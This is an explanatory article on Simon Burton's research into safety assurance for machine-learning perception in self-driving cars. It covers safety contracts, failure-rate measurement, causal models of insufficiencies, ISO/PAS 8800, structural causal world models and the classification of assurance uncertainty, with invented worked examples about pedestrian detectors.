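# Simon Burton on uncertainty and causal models in machine learning safety assurance

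## What a safety argument for a learned component has to show

Safety assurance is the engineering work of justifying the claim that a system is acceptably safe, usually before anyone depends on it. For most of the field's history, the software followed rules that programmers wrote and reviewers could read. A machine learning component, such as a camera-based pedestrian detector, instead gets its behaviour from millions of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts on example images, and no document states in full what the detector should do with every image it might receive. Engineers who want to put such a component in a car still have to explain why its mistakes will be rare enough and what justifies their confidence.

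Simon Burton came to this problem from the car industry. After a doctorate at York, he managed research and development at companies including DaimlerChrysler and Bosch. He joined the leadership of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich in September 2020, according to the University of York's *Shaping the problems that need solving*. He now holds the Chair of Systems Safety at York and is Business Lead of its Centre for Assuring Autonomy. The University of York's *Our team* page also lists him as convenor of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) working group on safety and AI for road vehicles. He led the group's development of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification for AI in series-production vehicles.

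### Claims, assumptions and evidence

The central document in this work is the assurance argument, which gives checkable reasoning from evidence and stated assumptions to a claim, here that a system is acceptably safe. In an invented example, the claim is that a detector locates pedestrians ahead of the car to within 20 centimetres, and fails to do so no more often than a stated limit. The assumptions are that the car drives on city streets below 50 km/h and that its camera is clean. The evidence is test results on labelled images, with a record of how the team chose the images. The record matters because good results on images from one city do not, without further argument, support a claim about another.

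Engineers often draw such arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation, which puts claims ("goals") in rectangles and evidence ("solutions") in circles. Other shapes show the assumptions, the context and the strategy for breaking a large claim into smaller ones. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, drew one of these arguments for a generic learned component. Its strategy is to show that the team has found the model's limitations and their causes, and has either reduced them or compensated for them elsewhere. The argument assumes that software bugs and hardware failures are covered separately.

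### Correct execution, wrong answer

That division of labour follows two standards. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for functional safety, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, for example because of a programming error or a random chip failure. But a detector with no faults in its code or processor can still miss a person in a dark poncho crossing the road, and this is not a malfunction. The usual remedies are of little use here, because a code review would find no error and a second processor running the same network would miss the same person.

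Åsljung gave the example of a vision sensor that cannot classify a type of object because its training data contained no examples of it (*On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, 2017). Åsljung also noted that ISO 26262 does not explicitly describe how to derive or verify requirements for such cases.

ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", fills the gap with two concepts that explain how a hazard can arise without a fault. An insufficiency is a latent limitation of the specification or the trained model. A triggering condition is an operating circumstance that exposes an insufficiency and can lead to a hazard. In the example, the insufficiency is the detector's poor recognition of unusual outlines, and the triggering condition is the poncho at dusk.

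*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the order of work under ISO 21448. Engineers specify the system, identify its hazards and decide how much residual risk (the risk of harm that remains after all safety measures) is acceptable. They then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and change the design where necessary. Next, they test the system on known hazardous scenarios, then use exploratory driving and long fleet trials to test it on unknown ones. After release, they monitor it in the field. The unknown scenarios are the hard part for a learned component, because nobody can list in advance the inputs missing from the training and test data.

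### The safety contract

To test a claim about a model, engineers first have to state it precisely. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" will not do, as Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, pointed out. The requirement has to fix what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much obstruction the system should detect one, and how many consecutive misses it can tolerate before the car does something unsafe. Burton puts the result in the form of a safety contract: whenever the inputs meet stated assumptions, the model's outputs meet stated guarantees. In symbols:

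for all i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of all inputs that could reach the detector, and i is one of them, such as a camera frame. A(i) is true if the frame meets the assumptions: a clean lens, a city street, a speed below 50 km/h. M(i) is the output for that frame, such as a set of boxes around people. G(i, M(i)) is true if that output is good enough, for example if every pedestrian within 50 metres has a box in the right place. In the 2022 paper, M includes any later processing that catches the network's errors, so a miss that a plausibility check corrects does not break the contract.

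The arrow means "implies", and an implication is true whenever its first half is false. A frame from a mud-covered camera breaks the assumptions, so it cannot violate the contract, whatever the detector outputs. Engineers can therefore legitimately make the contract easier to satisfy by narrowing the assumptions, though the car can then drive in fewer places. They also need a separate argument that the assumptions hold on the road, a need that Burton acknowledges but sets aside.

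No realistic detector satisfies the contract for every input. The version that matters in practice is probabilistic:

[sum of P(i) over inputs where A(i) and G(i, M(i)) both hold] ÷ [sum of P(i) over inputs where A(i) holds] ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. These probabilities add up to one over all inputs. AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest probability of meeting the guarantees that counts as acceptably safe. If the permitted frames have a total probability of 0.8, and those on which the detector also meets its guarantees have a total of 0.7992, the ratio of the second to the first is 0.999, which just satisfies an acceptance criterion of 0.999.

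Whether 0.999 is good enough depends on the guarantees. At ten frames a second, it allows 36 failing frames an hour. These may do no harm if they are scattered across the hour, but if they are consecutive, the car fails to detect a pedestrian for 3.6 seconds. The formula gives the same number in both cases, which is why Burton's list of possible guarantees includes a limit on successive errors. The formula also weights failures by how often they occur, not by how much harm they do, so a team that cares more about some misses than others has to write separate guarantees for them.

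The acceptance criterion must also come from outside the formula. In the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024), Burton described "How safe is safe enough?" as a question for governance and ethics as well as engineering. ISO 21448 gives a worked example for automatic emergency braking, which Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct. A car that brakes for no reason may get hit from behind, so the rate of unintended braking should not exceed the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, which is known from traffic statistics. This limit applies to the whole vehicle per kilometre, and engineers must still convert it into a limit for the detector per input.

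### The measured failure rate

Nobody knows P(i) for city traffic, so Burton instead uses the measured failure rate, which is the share of tested inputs on which the guarantees fail.

λ = (number of tested inputs where A(i) holds and G(i, M(i)) fails) ÷ (number of tested inputs where A(i) holds)

If 1 − λ reaches the acceptance criterion, the team has some reason to infer that the real system would meet it too. But the formula no longer includes the probability of each input, so it treats all tested inputs as equally likely on the road. Burton notes that test inputs should therefore reflect the distribution expected in operation.

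In an invented example, a detector fails on 1 in 1,000 frames in ordinary conditions and 1 in 25 frames in night rain, which makes up 5% of the driving. Three teams each test it on 100,000 frames with different shares of night rain, and each happens to see exactly the number of failures expected for its share.

| Night rain in the test set | Failures, ordinary frames | Failures, night-rain frames | Measured failure rate | Guarantees met |
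|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (too little) | 99 | 40 | 0.139% | 99.861% |
| 5% (as on the road) | 95 | 200 | 0.295% | 99.705% |
| 50% (too much) | 50 | 2,000 | 2.050% | 97.950% |

The first team wrongly approves the detector if the acceptance criterion is 99.8%, and the third team wrongly rejects the same detector if the criterion is 99.5%.

Testing heavily in night rain is still sensible, because the team learns far more about that condition from 2,000 failures than from 40. The mistake is to count all frames equally afterwards. If the third team multiplies each condition's failure rate by its share of real driving, it gets the right answer: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%. That answer depends on the 5% being accurate. If night rain were 2% of driving, the same sum would give 0.178%, and the detector would pass at 99.8%. Burton thinks no one can perfectly characterise these shares for a system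 as complex as a self-driving car, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation.

Real detectors behave much like this. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, and counted how many of the people in the validation images it found. It found 16,101 of 24,650 people (65%) overall, and also 65% on clear days. It found 58% on rainy nights, and 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. (Their estimate for fog is 25%, above the raw share of 23%, because the method starts from an assumption of even odds, which still affects the result when there are so few cases.) The fog cases are so few that finding all 22 people would have raised the overall figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

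Herd and colleagues also recombined the results for the separate conditions into one figure. It matched the pooled 65.32%, as it had to, because the weights came from the same images. Correcting for the rarity of fog in the test set would require outside information about how often fog occurs where the cars will drive.

### Why road testing does not settle the matter

Testing on public roads avoids the sampling problem, because inputs arrive with their true frequencies, but it takes a lot of driving. Suppose collisions happen independently at a constant average rate of r per kilometre. The chance of driving d kilometres without one is then e^(−rd). For 95% confidence, a car at the highest acceptable rate should have no more than a 5% chance of finishing the test without a collision. Taking r as that rate and setting e^(−rd) = 0.05 gives rd = ln 20 ≈ 3, so d ≈ 3/r. By this "rule of three",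 the car must drive three times the acceptable average distance per collision without having one.

If one collision per 3.85 million km is acceptable, the car must cover about 11.5 million km. A hundred test cars averaging 40 km/h for eight hours a day would need almost a year. Betschinske and colleagues give the same formula from an annex of ISO 21448 and list its assumptions, including a constant rate of events. The night-rain example doesn't fit that assumption well, because a car's failure rate changes with the weather.

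A good car can also fail the test, since one with half the acceptable collision rate has only a 22% chance of completing the 11.5 million km without a collision. Even a car with a tenth of the acceptable rate fails about one test in four. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the team cannot keep driving after a collision until the average looks better, because that would raise the chance of passing a bad car above 5%. If the team wants to allow one collision, it has to decide that before the test starts, and the test then takes about 18 million km.

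Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so the distances needed are much longer. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for a safety architecture for self-driving cars, cites 275 million miles as the distance needed for 95% confidence that such cars kill no more often than human drivers, who cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. The hundred test cars would take 38 years to drive that far. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) requires 30 billion miles for a car a thousand times safer than a human driver. That requirement is lenient, because it covers only one average interval between fatal errors and the rule of three would require three. The same paper points out that a company can accumulate easy miles on empty roads, so the sampling problem also applies to the choice of route.

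One way to shorten the test is to count unintended brakings instead of collisions. If only one braking in fifty ends in a collision, engineers can set the acceptable rate fifty times higher and finish after about 230,000 km. But this method requires knowing that probability, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that such probabilities can depend on the system under test. They reviewed ten approaches to reducing the distance and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace road testing.

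*Certified Control* treats the accumulated mileage as invalid once the developer updates the software. That is too strict for an unrelated change, such as one to the radio, but retraining a detector can alter its response to any image, including those it used to get right. To reuse the old mileage, the developer has to show that the new version is no worse in the respects that matter, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established method for adjusting figures from an earlier system to a later one. A large fleet will eventually cover the required distance with customers on board, but that is too late to inform the decision to release.

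Burton still considers measurement useful. Failure counts are the first of four categories of evidence in his 2022 framework, but he expects them to be insufficient unless engineers also understand why the model fails and on which inputs.

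## How flaws in a model lead to hazards: the causal models of 2022 and 2026

In 2022, Burton adapted a 2004 model of dependable computing by Avizienis and colleagues to explain why learned components fail. In the original model, a fault puts a system into an erroneous state, and this error can lead to a failure. For example, a programmer's mistake is a fault, the wrong number it leaves in memory is an error, and the system fails if that number reaches the brakes. Engineers can remove the fault or stop the error from spreading. Burton's version keeps both options but replaces the programmer's mistake with a limitation that a network acquires in training.

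### From training data to an unsafe action

The detector that misses a person in a dark poncho can illustrate the whole chain:

1. The training images include few people in loose clothing (the cause).
2. The trained network is therefore poor at recognising unusual outlines (the insufficiency).
3. Someone in a dark poncho crosses the road at dusk (the triggering condition).
4. The network puts no box around the person (the wrong output).
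5. A later check looks for boxes that jump implausibly between frames, but here there is no box to check (the failed post-processing).
6. The car does not slow down (the unsafe action).

If a radar picks up the person and the car brakes, the network has still made an error, but the system has not failed.

Causes can be in the training data or the network's architecture. Engineers may also know too little about the conditions the detector will operate in, or those conditions may change after training. Burton also mentions "scalable oversight", the difficulty of supervising a system across far more cases than people can check.

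Engineers can follow the chain in either direction. Working forwards, they list the ways the network could be deficient and ask what each could lead to, much as they do in failure modes and effects analysis, a long-established method for mechanical and electronic parts. Working backwards, they start from a failure in testing and look for its cause. In both cases they also look for anything that could weaken the remedy. For instance, adding images of ponchos does little good if hardly any exist.

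### Two rows of the pedestrian table

Burton applied the analysis to pedestrian detection. The system has to detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. He left N and the other limits for each project to set. These are two rows from his table, slightly reworded:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure and metric | Operation-time measure and metric |
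|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification, lack of scalable oversight | Balanced training set; coverage of a model of the operational design domain | Comparison with other sensor data; diagnostic coverage |
| False alarm | Poor generalisation | Shift in conditions | None | Out-of-distribution detection; diagnostic coverage |

The poncho belongs in the first row. Engineers balance the training set by adding images of people and conditions that it under-represents. They then measure what share of the conditions in a structured description of the domain appear in the data. This metric misses any condition that the description leaves out, so a training set without a single poncho can score 100% if nobody thought to include loose clothing.

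For the second row, suppose a city puts up life-size advertising figures after the car has gone on sale, and the detector mistakes them for people. Burton lists no design-time measure against such a shift, only a check during operation that flags images unlike those in the training set. The metric is the share of errors this check catches. Elsewhere in the table, Burton lists no operation-time measure for objects that the network puts in the wrong class, so the team has to solve that problem in design.

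### Four categories of evidence

Burton's first category of evidence is the measured failure rate of the whole system, including its post-processing. He notes that the lower the acceptable rate, the more precise the estimate must be, which is also why road tests for rare events take so much driving.

The second category contains tests for specific insufficiencies in the network. Some examine how its errors are distributed. Post-processing can often filter out scattered errors, but several in a row are harder to catch. Misses may also be harder to catch than false alarms, and more dangerous. Burton therefore sees limited value in the usual benchmark scores, which summarise performance in a single number. Other tests check whether the network handles every relevant kind of input, and how far sensor noise or deliberate manipulation can alter an image before the output becomes wrong. Engineers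 can also look inside the network, for example with heat maps of the image regions that influenced an output. Burton treats this mostly as supporting evidence, because a heat map does not directly measure errors.

The third category is operation-time measures. Some extend the network to also estimate how certain its outputs are. Others check the outputs for implausible movements or repeat the task with a different sensor. The car can also drive more slowly in bad weather, which relaxes the requirements on the detector. The evidence for each measure is the share of dangerous errors it catches.

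The fourth category covers design changes. The team can choose different training data, architectures or learning techniques, or restrict where the car may drive.

Each category helps the team interpret or improve the others. The team might notice misses at dusk in the failure counts, then use targeted tests to trace them to loose clothing. It then measures how many of those misses the radar catches. If too many remain, it adds training images and starts again, because the retrained network may have new weaknesses. Burton expects that in many applications the team will never reach a convincing argument unless it narrows the operating conditions or accepts that the function will sometimes be unavailable.

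Safety goals can also conflict. A detector that reports every doubtful shape misses fewer people but causes more braking for shadows. Burton suggests that if post-processing removes most false alarms, the team can tune the network to reduce misses.

### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the network's errors of a given kind that an operation-time measure catches. In an invented example, a camera-based detector misses 2% of pedestrians and a radar check catches 90% of those misses:

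2% × (1 − 0.90) = 0.2%

If the camera misses 2% of pedestrians and the radar finds 90% of those, the system as a whole misses 0.2%. A radar that finds 90% of all pedestrians may do much worse on the ones the camera misses, because a person half hidden behind a parked van is hard for both sensors to detect. If it finds only half of them, the system misses 1% of pedestrians, five times as many. Multiplying the two sensors' overall miss rates is valid only if their misses are statistically independent.

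Coverage can also be high on average but dangerously low in one condition. Suppose a fifth of the camera's misses happen in night rain. If the radar catches 70% of those and 95% of the rest, overall coverage is still 90%. But if only 5% of pedestrian encounters are in night rain, the system misses 2.4% of people in those encounters, twelve times the overall rate. Burton asks engineers to argue coverage separately for each class of insufficiency or error, which would expose this problem if night rain is one of the classes.

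Coverage can also change after retraining. Suppose new training images halve the camera's misses from 2% to 1%, but the radar would have caught all the additional people the camera now finds. The system still misses 0.2% of pedestrians, and the radar now catches 80% of the camera's misses instead of 90%, even though the radar itself hasn't changed. A team that kept using the old coverage figure would calculate that the system misses 0.1% of pedestrians and wrongly conclude that retraining had improved it.

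### The leap of faith

Burton combined the test results and the coverage figures in one inference. In slightly simplified notation, with m for the trained network without its post-processing:

[E₁(S₁, m) ≥ VT₁ and OT₁(S₁, m) ≥ DC₁] and … and [Eₙ(Sₙ, m) ≥ VTₙ and OTₙ(Sₙ, m) ≥ DCₙ] ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

Each bracket concerns one property of the network, such as its robustness to noise. S₁ is a set of test inputs that meet the safety contract's assumptions, E₁ is the test result on that set, and VT₁ is the validation target, the lowest result that counts as a pass. OT₁ is the share of the related errors that the operation-time measures catch, and DC₁ is the share they need to catch. On the right, λ is the measured failure rate and AC the acceptance criterion. In words, if every test result reaches its validation target and every operation-time measure reaches its coverage target, engineers infer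 that the system meets the acceptance criterion.

The arrow is labelled "ind" because the inference is inductive, so the conclusion can be false even if everything on the left is true. A model might pass every test of robustness, night vision and crowded pavements without ever being tested on wheelchair users. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and asks engineers to choose evidence that makes the leap as small as possible. They have to argue that the properties they tested are linked to dangerous failures and that the tests measured those properties accurately.

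Setting the targets is difficult too. For a single kind of error, such as a miss, the arithmetic of the radar example is enough. But a robustness test might show that the output stays correct under noise up to a certain strength, and there is no obvious way to convert that into failures per frame. Burton says the targets depend on the requirements and the property in question, but he gives no general method for calculating them from the acceptance criterion. Even a sound inference would establish only the measured failure rate, which is a proxy for the rate on the road.

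The causal model of 2022 is a qualitative chain for organising this analysis. It has no equations linking causes to effects, and Burton does not use it to estimate causal effects. An engineer can use it to work out that too few images of night rain may lead to a collision, but not how many collisions another 10,000 such images would prevent. Burton wanted later research to supply some of these numbers. He observed that machine learning researchers tended to optimise single properties without showing whether this could ever lead to acceptable safety, and he asked them to show that their methods reduce the overall rate of safety-related failures.

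### What the road-vehicle specification adopted

At the end of the 2022 paper, Burton proposed that the standards then in preparation, including ISO/PAS 8800, should refer to a causal model of safety. According to ISO's introduction, the version of ISO/PAS 8800 published in December 2024 proposes a causal model of where functional insufficiencies come from and uses it to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. One clause covers the "cause-and-effect chain" and classes of root cause. Others cover categories of evidence, safety analysis and measures during operation, all of which have counterparts in Burton's framework.

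Burton led the group that developed the specification, so its contents are weak evidence that other engineers independently reached the same view. They do show that the approach has moved from a research paper into guidance for carmakers. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low residual risk, because AI methods and uses vary so much and change so quickly, so manufacturers have to build their own assurance arguments for each project.

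The specification does not cover hazard analysis for the vehicle as a whole, which remains with older standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO has listed the specification as "to be revised" since February 2026.

### From a chain to equations

Researchers at York have since turned to models that engineers can calculate with. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (2026), Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, with Burton and other colleagues, proposed a formal description of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. It covers the system's surroundings, context and internal state in a form that people can read and a computer can check.

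The method builds on structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop. Such a model has a set of variables and, for each variable that depends on others, an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and a random term for everything the model leaves out. A very small model of driving could look like this:

visibility = f(weather, chance)
speed = g(visibility, chance)
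late detection = h(visibility, speed, chance)

"Late detection" means that the car notices a pedestrian too late to stop. To find out what would happen if every car drove slowly, engineers replace the second equation with "speed = slow" and leave the others alone. Pearl calls this an intervention, and its result can differ sharply from a prediction based on past records. In an invented example, a fleet's records show the following:

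| Conditions | Share of encounters with pedestrians | Late detections |
|---|---|---|
| Poor visibility, slow car | 18% | 2% |
| Poor visibility, fast car | 2% | 10% |
| Good visibility, slow car | 16% | 0.1% |
| Good visibility, fast car | 64% | 0.5% |

Slow cars detect pedestrians late in 1.1% of their encounters and fast cars in only 0.8%. Slow driving is a sign of poor visibility, so a purely predictive model would correctly predict more late detections when a car is driving slowly. But making the cars speed up would cause more late detections. Their speed doesn't affect visibility, which is poor in 20% of encounters, so if all the cars drove slowly, the rate would be 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.48%. If they all drove fast, it would be 2.4%.

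In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a post for the University of York, Zou (2026) used poor visibility to make the same distinction. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with a higher risk of collision, but a safety engineer also needs to know how safety changes when visibility deteriorates or a sensor degrades. World models are the internal representations that many AI systems learn in order to predict what will happen around them. Zou considers them valuable but notes that they usually leave operating assumptions and safety limits unstated.

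Structural Causal World Models state these explicitly. Zou and colleagues combine causal links with probabilities and symbolic constraints, which are rules such as "below 50 metres of visibility, drive no faster than 30 km/h". They intend the models for several stages of safety work. In hazard analysis, engineers would follow the links from a condition such as fog to a dangerous outcome. They would then derive requirements from the same links. In the invented fleet, a requirement to drive slowly in poor visibility would cut late detections from 0.90% to 0.74% of encounters. Once the car is on the road, a run-time monitor could estimate the visibility and enforce the requirement.

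A shared model could also help keep these stages consistent. Zou warns that the perception software, the simulator, the run-time monitor and the safety case may each be based on different assumptions about the system's limits. If the test team counts 80 metres of visibility as poor and the monitor reacts only at 50, nobody has shown that the car is safe between those distances.

The calculation for the fleet assumes that visibility is the only common cause of speed and late detection, which the fleet's records cannot confirm. Crowded streets could be another, because they slow the cars down and hide people who then step out from behind vans. In that case the figure of 0.48% would be wrong, however many encounters the fleet had recorded. Engineers have to use what they know about driving to justify each link they draw or leave out.

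Larger models also require far more probabilities. If late detection had ten yes-or-no causes and engineers made no simplifying assumptions about how they combine, they would have to estimate 1,024 probabilities, many of them for combinations that hardly ever occur. Leaving out causes makes the model manageable but less accurate about real driving conditions.

Zou and colleagues present the method as applicable in any safety-critical field and illustrate it with examples from automated driving. In their abstract, they mention no test of whether engineers find more hazards with it than with existing methods. Until someone runs such a comparison, the case for the method rests on its logic and the examples.

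A related project may provide a setting for testing causal claims. In April 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, awarded £460,000 to a University of York team led by Burton that includes Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi. The money comes from ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, whose director, David Dalrymple, wants to prove that developers can build AI with quantitative safety guarantees. According to the university's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), the team will use simulated driving to study what happens when safety assurance has to cover broader AI functions as well as narrow components such as object classifiers. A simulator is well suited to testing causes because engineers can thicken the fog, hold everything else fixed and count the late detections. Whether they would get the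 same count on a real street depends on how closely the simulator reproduces fog, sensors and pedestrian behaviour.

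## Where doubt enters the argument, and how much can be removed

The failure rate measured with test images, test tracks or simulators may differ from the failure rate on the road. Burton and Herd's 2023 paper, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, is about this difference, which they call the "assurance gap". Engineers cannot calculate the size of the gap because they don't know the true failure rate. Not knowing its size is a form of assurance uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, and so of confidence, about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid.

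Part of the gap arises because the team tests only a sample of inputs, and part because it often cannot measure the guarantees directly, so it measures properties that it believes correlate with them. Suppose the guarantee is that the car knows each pedestrian's position to within 20 centimetres, but the test only checks whether the detector's box overlaps a hand-drawn box by at least half. The detector fails this test on 0.2% of frames. On another 0.3%, the box passes but misplaces the person by more than 20 centimetres. The true failure rate on these frames is 0.5%, but repeating the overlap test on more frames would still give a rate of about 0.2%.

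Assurance uncertainty is different from residual risk, because a car can be safe even if the argument for its safety is poor. Suppose team A can show that its detector fails on 0.19% to 0.21% of frames, while team B estimates 0.1% for its own but cannot rule out 2%. Team B may have the safer detector, but team A knows its failure rate much more precisely. More testing could reduce team B's doubt without changing the detector, and might show that the failure rate is higher than the team estimated.

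Assurance uncertainty is also different from the confidence score that a detector attaches to each box. Burton and Herd warn that these scores may not match how often the detector is right. Learning theory assumes enough independent samples and the same conditions in training and use, and these assumptions often fail in practice. Engineers can compare scores with results. If only 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.98 contain a person, the detector is overconfident. But even accurate scores don't help when the detector misses a person altogether, because there is no box to score.

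### Three sources of doubt

Burton and Herd adapted a 1995 classification by Lovell, who sorted the uncertainty in decisions by whether it comes from the world, the evidence or the decision-maker. For a learned component, the corresponding sources are the environment and task, the data, and the trained model.

City traffic is too varied and changeable for anyone to model in full, which also makes it hard to specify what a car should do. Designers want the car not to hit people, and a human driver understands what that includes without a list. They might tell a detector to look for "upright figures at least 80 centimetres tall", which leaves out someone who has fallen in the road. The difference between what designers intend and what they specify is called a "semantic gap". Burton and Herd attribute it to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system and its interactions,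 and the transfer of decisions from people to a machine that lacks their understanding of context.

Machine learning lets engineers supply examples instead of a definition. But in the slides for a talk on *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton warned of a "specification paradox". If engineers use learning because they cannot specify the behaviour, how can they define the conditions under which it is safe? Test images from the same source as the training images may share their omissions. If nobody photographed a person lying in the road, the detector is neither trained nor tested on that case.

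The data can also be wrong. Sensors have limited resolution and fields of view, and people who label images make mistakes, sometimes more often for one kind of pedestrian than another. Computer-generated images reduce labelling errors but may not look enough like real streets.

The model adds doubt because engineers cannot easily predict how it will respond to new inputs or to slightly altered versions of familiar ones. Burton and Herd argue that a model works best when its complexity suits the task. A network that is too complex may fit noise, and one that is too simple may miss relationships that matter.

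Burton and Herd regard assurance uncertainty as a kind of observation uncertainty, because engineers observe the finished system through a limited set of tests. The car similarly observes the street through imperfect sensors.

### How deep the doubt goes

Engineers can put numbers on some of this doubt but not all of it. Burton and Herd start from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight made in 1921. In a decision under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities; in a decision under uncertainty, they do not know the probabilities. Safety assurance should turn the decision to release a system into a decision under risk. To judge how close a team has come, Burton and Herd combine two scales. One is from a 2012 chapter by the economist Sheila Dow, and they use its first four levels:

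| Level | What the doubt concerns | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance variation in the world | The number of misses differs from day to day |
| 2 | Degree of belief, given the evidence | The miss rate has a confidence interval |
| 3 | Completeness of the evidence | The test images may include too little night rain |
| 4 | Knowledge of the underlying structure | Nobody may know all the conditions that cause misses |

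Dow's *The Issue of Uncertainty in Economics* (2003) explained the problem behind level 4. An economist who treats shocks as measurable randomness has to know that they are random, and may have no basis for knowing it. Institutions and habits also change unpredictably, so no model can fully capture an economy. City traffic has the same problem, since new kinds of vehicles appear and people change how they use the road.

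The other scale grades how difficult a judgement is. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, distinguish certainty, mild uncertainty (enough information for a precise judgement), severe uncertainty (enough only for a partial or imprecise one) and ignorance (no relevant information). In their example, someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and found it fair can confidently give heads a probability of one half on the next toss, while someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias may reasonably refuse to choose a figure.

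Bradley and Drechsler also argue that converting one kind of uncertainty into another makes the uncertainty more severe. A safety team could face this problem if it added "any other road user" to its list of pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The list would then be complete, but nobody would know how often the new category would occur or how the detector would respond to it.

Burton and Herd apply the severity scale within each of these four levels. They define a high-confidence argument as one whose assertions have only mild uncertainty at every level.

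A narrow confidence interval meets this standard only at levels 1 and 2. Suppose a detector fails on 200 of 100,000 test frames, or 0.2%. The 95% confidence interval is 0.17% to 0.23%, but only if the frames are independent. If they come from 1,000 video clips of 100 frames each, and the detector fails either throughout a clip or not at all, the team has two failures in 1,000 trials. The interval is then about 0.02% to 0.72%.

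Even if the frames are independent, the evidence may be incomplete. Suppose wheelchair users appear in one frame in 1,000 on the road but in none of the test frames, and the detector fails on half of the frames that show them. The true failure rate is then 0.25%, which is outside the original interval. Another million frames without wheelchair users would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. If the team knows which images are missing, this is a level 3 problem, because the team can collect them. If nobody has thought of wheelchair users, it is a level 4 problem. At that level, Burton and Herd consider reliable numbers impossible, and a team may need knowledge from outside the system to discover what it has missed.

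The scales are harder to apply than this example suggests. Burton and Herd treat severity as separate from level, but also say growing uncertainty at one level marks a transition to the next. A team with few night images could therefore record either severe uncertainty at level 2 or incomplete evidence at level 3. Burton and Herd's own analysis of a pedestrian detector omits the severity for some entries and the level for one.

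### Three places to question an argument

Burton and Herd find the doubt in a particular argument using a method that Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues published in 2011 in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. The method splits the document into a safety argument, which sets out how the design deals with each hazard, and a separate confidence argument, which gives the reasons a sceptical reader should believe the safety argument. When engineers mix the two, the result tends to be long and rambling, and reviewers can easily overlook its weak points.

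The confidence argument connects to the safety argument at "assurance claim points", which engineers mark as black rectangles on the links of the diagram. Each one concerns one of three things:

- **Context:** Is the background information right? For example, a list of hazards has to suit this system and the way people will use it.
- **Evidence:** Is it trustworthy, and does it support the claim? Testers may have run a different version of the software by mistake.
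- **Inference:** If the supporting claims are true, does the conclusion follow? Dealing with two hazards makes a system safe only if there is no third.

At each claim point, the team gives its grounds for the assertion, identifies what it does not know, and argues that the remaining gaps are too small to matter. Hawkins and colleagues keep this reasoning qualitative but let others use numbers if they find them useful. Version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) later added claim points to the Goal Structuring Notation.

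Burton and Herd apply the method to a monitor that detects images unlike those in the training set. The claim is that the monitor makes pedestrian recognition safer, for instance because the car slows down whenever the monitor raises an alarm.

The context is the assumption that unfamiliar images will occur on the road and cause dangerous errors. To check this, the team has to define which images are familiar, which is difficult if it cannot fully define a pedestrian. An image of a man carrying a ladder, for example, could count as either.

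The evidence would come from experiments. A team that trained its detector on dry streets might show the monitor 1,000 images of snow and find that it flags 950. But this tests only a condition the team anticipated. Unfamiliar inputs are rare and hard to define, so the experiment cannot establish that the monitor would catch 95% of them on the road. The team also has to distinguish errors caused by unfamiliar inputs from errors with other causes.

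The inference can fail even if the monitor is perfect. If 100 of a detector's 1,000 dangerous misses are on unfamiliar images, the monitor can prevent at most 10% of the misses. If 600 are, it can prevent up to 60%. The team may not know which figure is closer to the truth, because the causes of a deep network's errors are hard to separate.

Burton and Herd recommend reducing doubt about the evidence with dedicated tests that include synthetic images. They recommend reducing doubt about the inference with experiments that measure how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how often they lead to errors. Doubt about the context comes from the definition of a pedestrian, so they suggest changing the task or the environment.

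### Reducing the doubt

A car that has to detect every obstacle, human or not, does not need a definition of a pedestrian. This removes much of the semantic gap, but a car that does not distinguish people from bollards cannot predict that a person might step off the kerb. The team can also narrow the operational design domain, for example to a fenced site with trained staff, where it can list what the car will meet far more completely than in a city.

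Burton and Herd then describe an "inner loop" of development, which resembles the cycle of testing, tracing errors and retraining in Burton's 2022 framework. If the evidence still falls short, the team can renegotiate the requirements with the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who might add another sensor. The team then examines the claim points in the completed argument and returns to the loop if it finds serious gaps.

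An "outer loop" begins after release. Suppose a shuttle is allowed to run in daylight below 30 km/h. If field data confirm the team's assumptions about traffic, the operator can ask to run it at dusk too, but only after the team has repeated the assurance work. If electric scooters become common and the detector misjudges their speed, the operator may have to restrict or withdraw the service until the team has a convincing new argument.

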